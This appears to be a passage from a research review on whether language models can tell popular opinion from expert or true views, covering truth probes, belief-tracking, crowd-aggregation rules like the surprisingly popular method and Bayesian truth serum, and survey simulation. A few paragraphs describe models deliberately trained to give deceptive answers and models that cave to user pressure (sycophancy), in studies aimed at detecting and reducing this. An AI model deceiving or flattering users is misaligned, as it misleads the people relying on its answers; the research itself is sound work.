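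However, the truth probe may partly respond to how likely a statement is in the current context. A prompt about Darwin makes Victorian text more likely, and Victorian writers often treated the aether as real. The aether claim could then keep a higher score than other falsehoods even if the model gives it no more credence. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief.

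The scores without any character help distinguish between these explanations. In Llama, era-believed statements averaged −1.10, era-false ones −0.97, and truths accepted at the time +0.41. If the probe simply measured how often people had asserted something, false claims that whole societies once accepted should have scored higher than claims they rejected, but they did not.

This counts against the simplest frequency explanation, but not against one that depends on context. Without a prompt about the past, modern text, which mostly mentions the aether as a mistake, probably has far more weight than Victorian text. A character prompt could change those weights. Researchers could test this by measuring how much each prompt changes a statement's text likelihood and checking whether that predicts the change in its probe score.

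Some of the effect in Llama does not depend on the particular character. With 32 examples about the matching character's life, claims believed in that character's era had an advantage of 0.88 at layer 30. Examples from the other 14 characters gave 0.67, and neutral facts, such as that Antarctica is the driest continent, gave about 0.33. Examples about other historical figures might suggest the past in general, but neutral facts should not. In Qwen, only the matching examples produced an advantage.

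The two sets of statements may also differ in ways other than whether people of the era believed them. Under the instructions, era-believed statements were supposed to be superseded theories and common misconceptions, while era-false statements could also be invented historical events. The 95.2% accuracy may therefore partly reflect the difference between a theory and a made-up event. Because Claude models both wrote and checked the statements, the labels reflect what a modern model associates with a period, which may not match what people then believed.

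### Keeping track of other people's beliefs

Short stories provide a cleaner test, because the experimenters decide both what is true and what each character knows. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) uses stories like one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker then replaces the oat milk with almond milk. If Noor doesn't see the swap, she still believes the pitcher contains oat milk.

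One probe was trained to detect what was really in the pitcher, and another to detect what Noor believed. This extended an approach that Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, had tried only on fine-tuned models of a single size. Across 12 models, the reality probe approached 100% accuracy. The belief probe reached about 80% in Llama-2-13B and 60% in Pythia-12B, and small changes to the prompt, such as adding random tokens, lowered its accuracy. The reality probe reached 95% even in a model with 70 million parameters, so it may only have matched the statement to words in the story.

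The models' answers also depended on these representations. Bortoletto and colleagues calculated a direction from the difference between right and wrong belief statements and added it to the activations. With this change to its activations, Llama-2-13B-chat answered correctly both when the character saw the change in the story and when she didn't in 91% of stories, up from 47%.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, examined how models separate a belief from reality when the prompt states both. They told models that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, then swapped small parts of the activations between prompts. One part held the colour, and replacing it changed the answer whether the question was about Anna or the cup. Another part, at the end of the question, selected which colour to report, and replacing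 it switched the answer between the colour Anna believed and the real one every time. With the neutral wording "The cup is", the models usually gave the real colour.

Role-play might work similarly, with the character determining which stored view the model reports. However, Anna's prompt specifies which colour is real, whereas text about amnesia contains both the popular claim and the expert one, and each author presents their own claim as true.

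Models can also fail to report a belief they seem able to represent. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, which tests whether models can distinguish belief, knowledge and fact. It has 13,000 questions based on 1,000 sentences, half of them true and half altered to be false. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand* (Dolan, 2025) summarises the results for 24 models, all since replaced by newer ones. The more recent of the 24 recognised a false belief 95% of the time when it belonged to another person, but only 62.6% when it belonged to the user. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% for a user's true beliefs to 64.4% for false ones, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90% to 14.4%.

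According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), senior researcher James Zou gives the example of a user who says they believe people use only 10% of their brains and then asks the model what they believe. The model responds that this is a myth. The good results for Mary suggest that the models can represent a false belief but tend to correct users, perhaps because of post-training. Wording also matters, since the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs fell from 94.2% to 63.6% when the question asked what the user "really" believes.

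KaBLE provides little evidence about how models represent popular opinion, because its false sentences are altered facts and not necessarily common mistakes. A model could score perfectly without knowing which falsehoods most people accept.

A model's reports about itself may be even less reliable. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), models answering without written reasoning were 99.7% accurate about the content of a teammate's false belief, but only 61.5% accurate about their own knowledge. Asking a model for its own view, rather than the crowd's or a character's, may therefore fail even if its activations contain an answer.

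### How far a past consensus can stand in for a present one

The role-play study shows that a model can express an earlier community's views without moving its own estimate far towards them, but not that the estimate would resist a mistake that is common now. Modern physicists reject the aether, and so does most modern text that discusses it, so a model would reach the right answer by following either the physicists or the text. The popular belief about amnesia has not been corrected as thoroughly.

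A past consensus may also have been a consensus among experts. Victorian physicists accepted the aether, and many other people had probably never considered it. The study therefore often compares the experts of one period with those of another. This tests whether a model can set aside an outdated expert view once the correction has spread, more than whether it separates expert opinion from public opinion.

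A model trained only on text from before the correction could help separate truth from expert opinion, and it would also be a closer match here. If the text ended before most doctors accepted germ theory, for instance, the theory would still be a minority view. Researchers could then test whether the model scored it higher than unpopular theories that later proved wrong. The model would need enough old text to learn well, and that text would have to include the evidence for germ theory.

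Researchers could also adapt the design to the present by replacing Darwin with a typical American adult and taking the statements from surveys. One set would contain false claims about memory that most of the public accepts, such as the one about amnesia, and the other would contain equally plausible false claims that most of the public rejects. The scores without any character would be the most informative. If the popular falsehoods scored higher even then, the model's own estimate, or the probe's reading of it, would partly reflect public opinion.

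## Asking models to predict the crowd

People who hold an expert minority view often know that most others disagree with them. Someone who knows that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania can usually guess that many people will name Philadelphia, which is bigger and more famous. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a way to use this knowledge to find the right answer when most people are wrong. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

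Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, illustrate the rule with invented numbers. Suppose 80% of people vote "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital, and 20% vote "no". The yes voters expect 95% of people to vote yes. The no voters know about the common mistake and expect 80%. The average prediction for "yes" is

$$0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.80 = 0.92$$

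"No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule picks "no" even though 80% of people voted "yes".

A language model could contribute to such a poll as an informed person does only if it kept what most people would answer separate from what it represents as true. If models can do this, asking them to predict the crowd might reveal an expert view without anyone identifying the experts.

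### Why predictions add information

Prelec and colleagues explain the rule by imagining two worlds, one in which Philadelphia is the capital and one in which it isn't. More people would vote yes in the first world. People know roughly how the vote would split in each world, but they aren't sure which one they live in, so their predictions fall between the two splits. The actual vote matches the split in the real world, so the correct answer gets more votes than people predict on average.

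Prelec and colleagues proved that votes and confidence alone can't do this by constructing two questions with the same votes and confidence but different correct answers. The average predictions below follow from their numbers.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
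| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes if the other answer were correct | 95% | 17% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Someone who saw only the first three rows would have to answer both questions the same way. The predictions distinguish the two questions because "yes" was less common than predicted for Philadelphia and more common than predicted for Columbia.

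### When the rule works

The proof assumes a very large group of honest, ideal reasoners. Each has independent evidence, and all agree on how the vote would split in each possible world. Real people don't fully meet these assumptions, but some departures do little harm. For example, if people find the prediction too hard and guess 50%, the result only moves closer to a majority vote.

Other departures matter more. In the Philadelphia example, the rule works because the yes voters overestimate how many people agree with them. If they predicted 75% instead of 95%, the average prediction would be 76%. "Yes" would then be surprisingly popular, so the rule would pick the wrong answer.

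Someone in the group must also have the relevant evidence. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong.

Across 490 questions put to people, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest on state capitals, at 48%, and smaller on trivia, at 14%. But it did worse than a majority vote at predicting American football games. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* reports that the rule picked 51.4% of results correctly, compared with 53.9% for the vote. Among participants whom a test had identified as experts, the rule was slightly ahead, with 60.2% against 59%. There may have been little hidden knowledge for the rule to find, because nobody knows who will win a future game the way some people know a state capital.

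The rule is closely related to the Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system that Prelec published in 2004 to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them. Each person's score has two parts. One rewards accurate predictions of how others will answer. The other rewards surprisingly common answers:

$$\log \frac{\text{actual share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{predicted share}}$$

The predicted share is a geometric mean, which gives low predictions more influence than an ordinary average does. In the Philadelphia example, this part of the score is about 1.11 for "no" and −0.14 for "yes". People who know the right answer therefore score higher by giving it than by following the crowd. Scoring answers by comparing them with other people's answers is called peer prediction.

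### Surprisingly likely answers

Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, adapted the idea to a single model, using text likelihood in place of votes. The score of an answer $r$ to a question $q$ is

$$\tau(r, q) = \frac{P(r \mid q)}{P(r \mid \text{“?”})}$$

The score is based on the answer's probability after the question, divided by its probability after a lone question mark. An answer scores well if the question makes it much more likely than usual. For example, a model might favour Amsterdam as the seat of the Dutch government because the name is common. Dividing by how common each name is helps the correct answer, The Hague.

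On TruthfulQA, picking the listed answer with the highest score was right 58% of the time with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, compared with 34% for picking the most probable answer. This result is less impressive than it looks, because picking at random would score roughly 46%: on average, about 3.5 of the 7.6 listed answers to each question are correct. Adjusting each answer's probability for its length also raised the same model's score to 54%.

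The method helped most on questions with a popular wrong answer. LLaMA-2's accuracy rose from 33% to 73% in the misconceptions category but fell from 75% to 8% in the misinformation category, where the correct answer is often "I have no comment." The model is presumably about as likely to give that answer after a bare question mark as after the question.

Goel checked that the method did not just reverse the model's choices. The method corrected 313 of LLaMA-2's wrong answers and made 120 right answers wrong, and it mostly improved scores on two ordinary common-sense tests. But the denominator measures how common a string of words is in general, not how many people would give that answer to the question. Goel also noticed that TruthfulQA scores could seem to improve further when the method favoured rare wording more strongly and gave less weight to the question. This suggests that true answers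 in TruthfulQA tend to have unusual wording, so the gains are weak evidence that the model distinguishes popular answers from true ones.

### Polling language models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested the original surprisingly popular rule on five open models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. They asked each model every question 25 times at each of two temperatures, and also asked for its confidence and a prediction of how the vote would go. They compared the rule with four other ways of combining the answers: a majority vote, the answer with the highest confidence, votes weighted by confidence, and votes weighted by predicted popularity. The questions covered general facts, common sense, future events and very hard expert topics.

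None of the five methods consistently did better than a single answer, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute to correlated errors. Voting helps when voters make different mistakes, as in the chess study. If 25 voters are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right about 85% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 60% when they all make the same ones. A model asked the same question repeatedly mostly makes the same mistakes. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed a model's most common answer on only 2.9% of questions.

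Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models random strings and asked for pseudo-random outputs, the outputs of different models were correlated. Shared knowledge can't explain this, because the task had no right answer. A panel of models therefore provides fewer independent judgements than it has members.

Stated confidence did not solve the problem, because it was a poor guide to correctness and tracked agreement nearly as closely as it tracked correctness. Predictions of an answer's popularity, however, correlated strongly with the actual votes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that models are better at predicting what other models will answer than at identifying what is true.

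This does not show that a model represents the crowd's view separately from its own. The prompt was "What percentage of language models will answer YES to this question?" A model can do well by predicting that other models will answer as it does. A person who did the same on the Philadelphia question would fail to predict the common mistake.

The prompt also specified the wrong crowd for this purpose, because it called for predictions about other language models rather than about people answering surveys. Even if a model has learned that many people think Philadelphia is the capital, it might predict that almost every language model will answer "no". That prediction would be reasonable, but it would leave out the knowledge of human error that makes the rule work.

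### The hardest questions

The results on the hardest questions are difficult to interpret. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues took these 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whose creators kept questions that leading models of the time had failed. The table gives accuracy at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Average single answer | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3% | 28.7% | 28.7% |
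| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1% | 11.7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7% | 8.7% | 8.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2% | 25.1% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4% | 20.2% | 25.4% |

Every figure is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the models were usually wrong together. Relying on confidence made this worse in one case, where GPT-OSS-120B's most confident answer was right only 2.8% of the time.

In an appendix, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues write that the surprisingly popular rule produced "large gains" on these questions, but the table shows almost none. In the main text, they report 80% accuracy for a reversed rule, which picks the surprisingly unpopular answer. That figure fits the table, where the ordinary rule averaged 19% accuracy across the five models, so the reversed rule would average about 81%.

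Doing the opposite of a majority vote would also have scored about 81%, so the predictions added nothing. Reversing the vote helps only when the models are mostly wrong, and a user without the correct answers would not know when to do it. Thirty-five questions are also too few for small differences to be reliable. For Qwen3-235B, the 95% confidence interval for the surprisingly popular rule runs from 11.4% to 40.0%.

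The paper has a new title for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*. The February abstract concluded that polling more answers "cannot" make models more truthful, but the ICML summary says only that it usually doesn't. The summary also suggests using agreement as a warning sign that a question needs more checking.

### Voting among different models

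Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, argue that the surprisingly popular rule should do worse than a majority vote among language models. They calculated how often each pair of models gave the same answer across many questions, rather than asking the models for predictions. In a simulation with four models that were right 60% to 90% of the time on two-choice questions, the surprisingly popular rule scored 79.9%, a majority vote 85.1%, and their own "inverse" rule 90.5%.

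With two choices, the inverse rule in effect gives more weight to models that usually agree with the others, while the surprisingly popular rule gives those models less. Giving them more weight makes sense if models make independent mistakes, because the models that agree most often are then the most accurate. But it would reduce the influence of an expert who regularly disagrees with a mistaken majority.

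Ai and colleagues also shuffled the answer labels on every question before calculating the predictions. This removes any information about which answer is popular, such as people's expectation that others will name Philadelphia. Their result therefore does not show that the rule would fail if models predicted how popular specific answers are.

On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the inverse rule raised the accuracy of four models from 89.3% to 90.0%. Ai and colleagues' best method, which estimates each model's accuracy and weights its vote accordingly, reached 90.4%. On questions where at least two models had chosen the same wrong answer, a majority vote was right 17.2% of the time, the inverse rule 18.7% and the best method 24.8%. Scores were bound to be low because Ai and colleagues chose these questions because models had got them wrong, but even the best method did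 no better than guessing among four choices.

In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, presented at ICML 2026, Liu had four models judge 871 code review items and predict one another's judgements. Every version of the truth serum was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. A smaller test that included TruthfulQA questions showed the same pattern. However, the truth serums reduced calibration error by 21% to 32%. They made the combined judgements less extreme, which slightly lowered accuracy but reduced overconfidence.

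This could still help someone looking for expert minority views. A panel that assigns a popular mistake a probability of 60% instead of 95% is still wrong, but it gives the user more reason to look further.

### Training models with truth serums

A truth serum can also serve as a reward during training. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward a model when its answer helps a separate, possibly much weaker model predict what others will answer. The weaker model first gives a probability for another model's answer $A_t$, then gives a new one after reading the answer $A_s$ that it is scoring. The reward is

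$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t)$$

If reading the answer raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. An answer that gives the weaker model no new information gets no reward. Qiu and colleagues reason that a well-informed answer can help predict less informed ones, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. An uninformed answer is less useful for predicting a well-informed one.

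The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. Training with the peer-prediction reward then recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that calculated the reward had only 135 million parameters. Asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly worked less well. In other tests, such judges did worse than guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than 100-fold.

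This is good evidence that peer prediction can discourage lying, but weaker evidence that it can recover an expert minority view. Three of the four models that produced the answers for the reward were honest and one was deceptive, so the honest answers were also in the majority. The theory also concerns honesty rather than accuracy, so a model that believes a popular misconception can report it and still satisfy the theorem. Qiu and colleagues mostly leave open what happens if several models coordinate their answers.

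Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used the Bayesian truth serum to train a model not to give in to users. For each question, they sampled a group of responses, each containing an answer and a prediction of how the rest of the group would answer. When a user pushes for an answer, the model can predict in each response that some of the others will agree with the user, so agreement is less surprising and receives a lower reward.

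After training, the model changed its answer under pressure 4% of the time, down from 23%. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%, without any correct answers in the training data. Removing the reward for accurate predictions eliminated the benefit. But a different truth serum, which requires no predictions, also worked, so Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the benefit came from the extra reward for rarer answers.

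The theory defines an honest answer as whatever the model believes after its earlier training. The method can therefore recover a correct answer when the model has been giving a different one that pleases the user. It does not help if the model's belief comes from a popular mistake.

### Correct minorities in groups of models

A correct minority always loses a vote, but it might persuade the majority in a discussion. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) put 32 copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in a group to discuss claims about the climate. Each copy started with an assigned opinion and read some of the others' messages over eight rounds.

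On four false claims, the correct side won only 28% to 45% of the discussions, even when 24 of the 32 copies started out correct. On three true claims, an average of 67% to 100% of the copies ended up on the correct side, even when only 4 of the 32 had started there.

Most of this difference came from the wording, because the model tended to accept whatever a claim asserted. When Fukushima rewrote the false claims so that the true position was the affirmative one, 98% to 100% of the copies ended up on the correct side. A correct minority could therefore win because its position was affirmative, whether or not it had better evidence. A second model with 8 billion parameters did not show this bias, and its results depended on the claim. Individual answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama showed no clear sign of it either, although Fukushima did not run that model in groups.

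*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared groups of models with 100 groups of people who had discussed the Wason task, a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each copy of a DeepSeek model one participant's initial answer and let the copies discuss the task. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The model versions of those groups did so 85.2% of the time in ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

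Agreement was a poor sign of accuracy. On the familiar version of the puzzle, 84% of the reasoning-mode groups agreed on the correct answer. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 74% of the groups agreed on a wrong answer. The new wording was less natural and may have made the puzzle harder, but the models did not disagree more.

Persuasion explains little of this in reasoning mode. When Shao hid the other members' messages, 91% of the groups still agreed on the familiar puzzle, compared with 31% in chat mode. The reasoning copies had mostly reached the same answer separately. They also kept their assigned answers only 17.1% of the time, so a minority view placed in such a group may disappear before any counterargument appears.

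### What evidence and checking add

Polling fails to correct mistakes that voters share because their votes rely on much the same information. A check that doesn't depend on the voters can identify a correct answer even when few of them give it. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 10% of independent samples and the same wrong answer in the rest. The chance that at least one of 25 samples is right is then about 93%. A majority vote would almost always pick the wrong answer, but a reliable check would find the right one whenever it appeared.

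In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to review several solutions to a problem and write a final answer, rewarding it only when that answer was correct. They mixed problems where most solutions were right with ones where only a minority were. The model did better than majority voting, even on solutions from stronger models than those whose solutions it was trained on. This is encouraging for cases where the minority is right, but the result came from tasks with answers that a computer could check.

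Forecasts are harder to check in advance, but they can be checked after the events. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) found that groups of language models were substantially less accurate than a prediction market, where people bet on future events. The gap remained when the market's forecasts dated from the end of each model's training data, so later news doesn't explain it. But the result may not hold for newer systems. A forecasting system can look for new evidence and learn from past mistakes, whereas the models polled by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues had to answer from memory.

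Checking matters even more when nobody has the right answer yet. Suppose most mathematicians assume something false. A poll of them, or of models trained on their papers, would presumably support it. The surprisingly popular rule could not help either, because nobody would yet have the evidence against the assumption. A model that worked through the problem at length might find a disproof, which a computer could check step by step.

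Such a disproof would be a well-supported claim that contradicts most experts, but it would not show that the model represented the claim as true before finding the disproof. Checking is harder outside mathematics because no proof checker can settle questions such as what happens to people with amnesia, so a model would need case reports and experiments. To test whether the model uses such evidence, researchers could first ask it what most people believe, then give it evidence for a different answer without indicating which side experts take.

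## Reproducing the spread of human opinion

To separate an expert minority view from majority opinion, a model would have to represent how common the view is, who holds it and how well the evidence supports it. Opinion surveys measure the first two. Their results are often broken down by politics, income or religion, so researchers can compare a model's answers with those of a known group. These studies mostly test whether models represent the public faithfully, and rarely test whether the popular answer is right.

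### Three aims

Pluralistic alignment means making models reflect disagreement among people instead of giving everyone a single approved answer. Sorensen and colleagues (2024) divided it into three aims. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets:

- Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views. The model would cover broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and keeping things as they are.
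- Steerable pluralism means answering from a requested perspective. If a user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, it would apply that priority throughout.
- Distributional pluralism means matching the proportions in a population. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% between the three options, the model would give each answer that often.

An Overton answer would include the expert view of amnesia, but might not mention that it is better supported than the others. A steerable model would give it to a user who asked what memory researchers think. A distributional model would give it in proportion to how many people in the population hold it.

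To present a range of views, a model must also be able to tell them apart. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 762 opinions on 100 controversial topics. Models asked to count the distinct opinions in a passage tended to count too many. A model that counts two phrasings of a popular claim as separate views could make the claim look better supported than it is.

Matching the overall proportions of opinion does not show that a model represents who holds which view. Suppose 10% of people are experts, all of them give the expert answer, and nobody else does. A model that gives this answer 10% of the time, whether it is simulating an expert or anyone else, matches the population's proportions exactly, but its answers don't distinguish experts from non-experts.

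### Why a 10% view gets 10% of the answers

If 1,000 users ask a distributional model about a question on which 10% of people hold the expert view, about 100 of them will get the expert answer and 900 the popular one. The strength of the evidence makes no difference:

| Evidence | Probability that the expert view is right | Share of people who hold it | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
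| Strongly favours the expert view | 95% | 10% | 10% |
| Favours neither view | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Strongly favours the popular view | 5% | 10% | 10% |

The usual measures of success reward this behaviour. One is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares $m_i$ and people's shares $h_i$:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |m_i - h_i|$$

The score is 0 when the model's spread of answers matches people's perfectly and 1 when the two have no answers in common. The model in the table scores 0 in every row. A model that always gave the expert answer would score 0.9, close to the worst possible result, even where the experts are right.

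### Human disagreement as a target

Wagner and Abend argue that researchers often confuse modeling goals that require different outputs. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but writers are more likely to mention heads than tails, so heads make up 70% of the tosses described in text. A model meant to reproduce the text should output "heads" 70% of the time. A model meant to predict the next toss should output "heads" every time, because heads is more likely than tails. A model meant to report the coin's bias should give 60%.

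They therefore object to treating how often a model gives an answer as the probability that the answer is correct. They also criticise work that treats the share of annotators who chose a label as the probability that the label is right, since a population can be misinformed. They prefer to have the model state a probability, although they acknowledge that these stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

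Their other objection applies even when every opinion is legitimate. In their flat-Earth example, a model that sampled its answers from public opinion would tell about one user in ten, with full confidence, that the Earth is flat. No user would learn from a single answer that people disagree. Wagner and Abend prefer an answer stating that most people think the Earth is round and that some reject this despite the scientific evidence.

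There is still a good case for modelling human variation in its own right. Facts alone cannot settle whether a city should have more car-free streets, and Wu and Bodhwani argue that a single preferred answer hides how common each position is. Pollsters and psychologists also need models that reproduce people's mistakes. Even on factual questions, keeping each annotator's judgement in a dataset preserves a lone expert's answer, which a majority label would discard.

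These positions conflict mainly when one number has to serve both purposes. A model could report that most Americans surveyed accepted the claim about amnesia, and also that the claim is almost certainly false. Many policy questions are harder to separate this way because they combine facts with values. Support for limits on carbon emissions, for example, depends partly on what a person thinks the emissions do and partly on how much they are willing to give up.

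### What models know about public opinion

Santurkar and colleagues (2023) helped establish this line of research with OpinionQA, which compares models' answers with US opinion surveys. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) reports that Santurkar's team found that models matched some demographic groups better than others and did not reflect a single neutral public opinion.

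In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) came closer to separating a model's own answer from its estimate of the majority's. They asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with statements from a set of 4,407, and whether they thought most other people would agree. An average of 23 people rated each statement. One score measured how often a model agreed with the majority, and another measured how often it correctly predicted the majority's answer.

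Models gave different answers about 10% of the time when asked whether they agreed with a statement and whether most people would. This happened mostly with sayings such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Of 21 people who rated that statement, 12 agreed with it. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but correctly predicted that most people would agree. A model that shares the majority view should give the same answer to both questions, so most of the statements can't show whether a model distinguishes its own view from the majority's.

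Nguyen and colleagues then combined the scores by taking the square root of their product. They define common sense as what a community shares, so the combined score favours models that repeat popular mistakes. Suppose the majority is wrong about 10% of the statements. A model that judged every statement correctly and always predicted the majority's opinion would score 90% for agreement and 100% for awareness, or about 95% combined. A model that made the same predictions but agreed with the majority on every statement, including the 10% it gets wrong, would score 100%.

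The best model scored 82.3%, and 25 of the 35 models scored below the median person. A low score could reflect either ignorance of what people think or disagreement with them, so the awareness score alone is more useful for expert minority views.

Language models seem to contain more information about public opinion than their imitations of individuals reveal. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 US adults. They divided the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, they either had the model answer 20 times as a member of the group or asked it what percentage of the group gave each answer.

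The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution than the simulated individuals were in 77.3% of the 1,680 cases. The simulated individuals gave answers that were far too alike, with a standard deviation on average 0.423 below that of real people's answers, while the standard deviation of the direct estimates was only 0.042 too high. However, the survey came out several months before the model's training data ended, so the model may have seen some of the results. Gong and colleagues also removed questions of factual knowledge, so their results can't show whether the model separates popular answers from true ones.

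A model's apparent knowledge of opinion can also come mostly from the prompt. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) examines model predictions of what people in different countries think others are willing to do about the climate. The models' accuracy depended on whether the prompt included survey figures for people's actual willingness. Their predictions relied mainly on those figures, and there was little sign that the models had memorised patterns for each country.

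### What post-training does to the spread

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two approaches in base and post-trained versions of three open models. It used 59 questions about the economy from a 2019 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. To simulate individuals, the models answered in free text without seeing the options, and a separate model sorted their answers into the survey's categories. The table shows the average total variation distance from people's answers, where lower is better.

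| Model | Simulated individuals, base | Simulated individuals, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made the simulated individuals much less representative, but it improved the stated percentages in two of the three models. Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on stating percentages, did best at 0.142. A post-trained model can therefore estimate fairly well how opinion divides, even though its own answers barely vary. This is some of the clearest evidence that models represent the spread of opinion separately from the answer they give.

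The base models' advantage is less impressive than it looks, because giving all four options equal shares would score 0.271, about the same as the base models' simulated individuals. They did better on a measure that gives credit for choosing a neighbouring option, beating equal shares in 20 of 21 comparisons.

Base models also made the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans too small, at about 70% of their real size. Post-trained models made these differences about twice as large as they really are, so their simulated voters were closer to stereotypes.

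Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model plays an assistant who is playing a voter, and that this narrows its answers. But the answers may instead narrow because post-training makes a model's output less random. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that reduced randomness is not the whole explanation. They tested how well models predicted the responses of 208,021 people in psychology experiments. If post-training only reduced randomness, the models' most probable answer would match people's choices as often as before, but it matched them less often.

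The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even as the base models became more human-like. The effect was among the largest on reasoning tasks, where people make systematic mistakes that developers train models to avoid. For someone seeking well-supported claims, part of this loss of human-likeness is an improvement.

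Other results suggest that the effect depends on the training data and the population. A model trained on people's responses to some of these experiments became better at predicting responses to new ones. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) compares four training stages of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Post-training made the model's answers less similar to people's answers on two sets of survey questions, but more similar on the World Values Survey, which covers many countries.

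### Comparing models with experts and the public

An ideal study would ask the public, specialists and a model the same questions, on topics where the public and the specialists disagree and the evidence shows who is right. There is little direct evidence, and the closest studies each lack at least one of these elements.

Economics would be a good place to start because the University of Chicago's business school regularly polls a panel of leading economists, and several researchers have put some of the same questions to the public. In a comparison of 19 questions described in Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else* (2013), the public usually disagreed with the economists on questions where the economists strongly agreed with one another.

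Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ* covers ten more recent statements. Among those who gave an opinion, 80% of the public and 7% of the economists favoured banning large companies from charging excessive prices during a market shock. 66% of the public and 12% of the economists blamed inflation partly on dominant companies using their market power to raise prices. The two groups almost completely agreed on securing supplies of semiconductors. The public sample had only 100 people, so its percentages are rough. Neither comparison included models.

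Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, asked 15 models to rate 885 statements from the economists' panels on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The models chose the economists' most common answer 45% to 65% of the time. Individual economists chose it 52.4% of the time, so most of the models matched the consensus at least as often as a typical panel member. The models did worse on statements that divided the economists, where the most common answer is also a less meaningful target.

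The prompt told each model that it was an expert academic economist, so the results do not show which side a model takes without that instruction. The models may also have memorized the panel's answers, which are published. Gürdal and Torul tested two models on questions from just before and just after their training data ended. Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors increased significantly on the later questions, which is consistent with memorization, but Claude 3 Haiku's did not.

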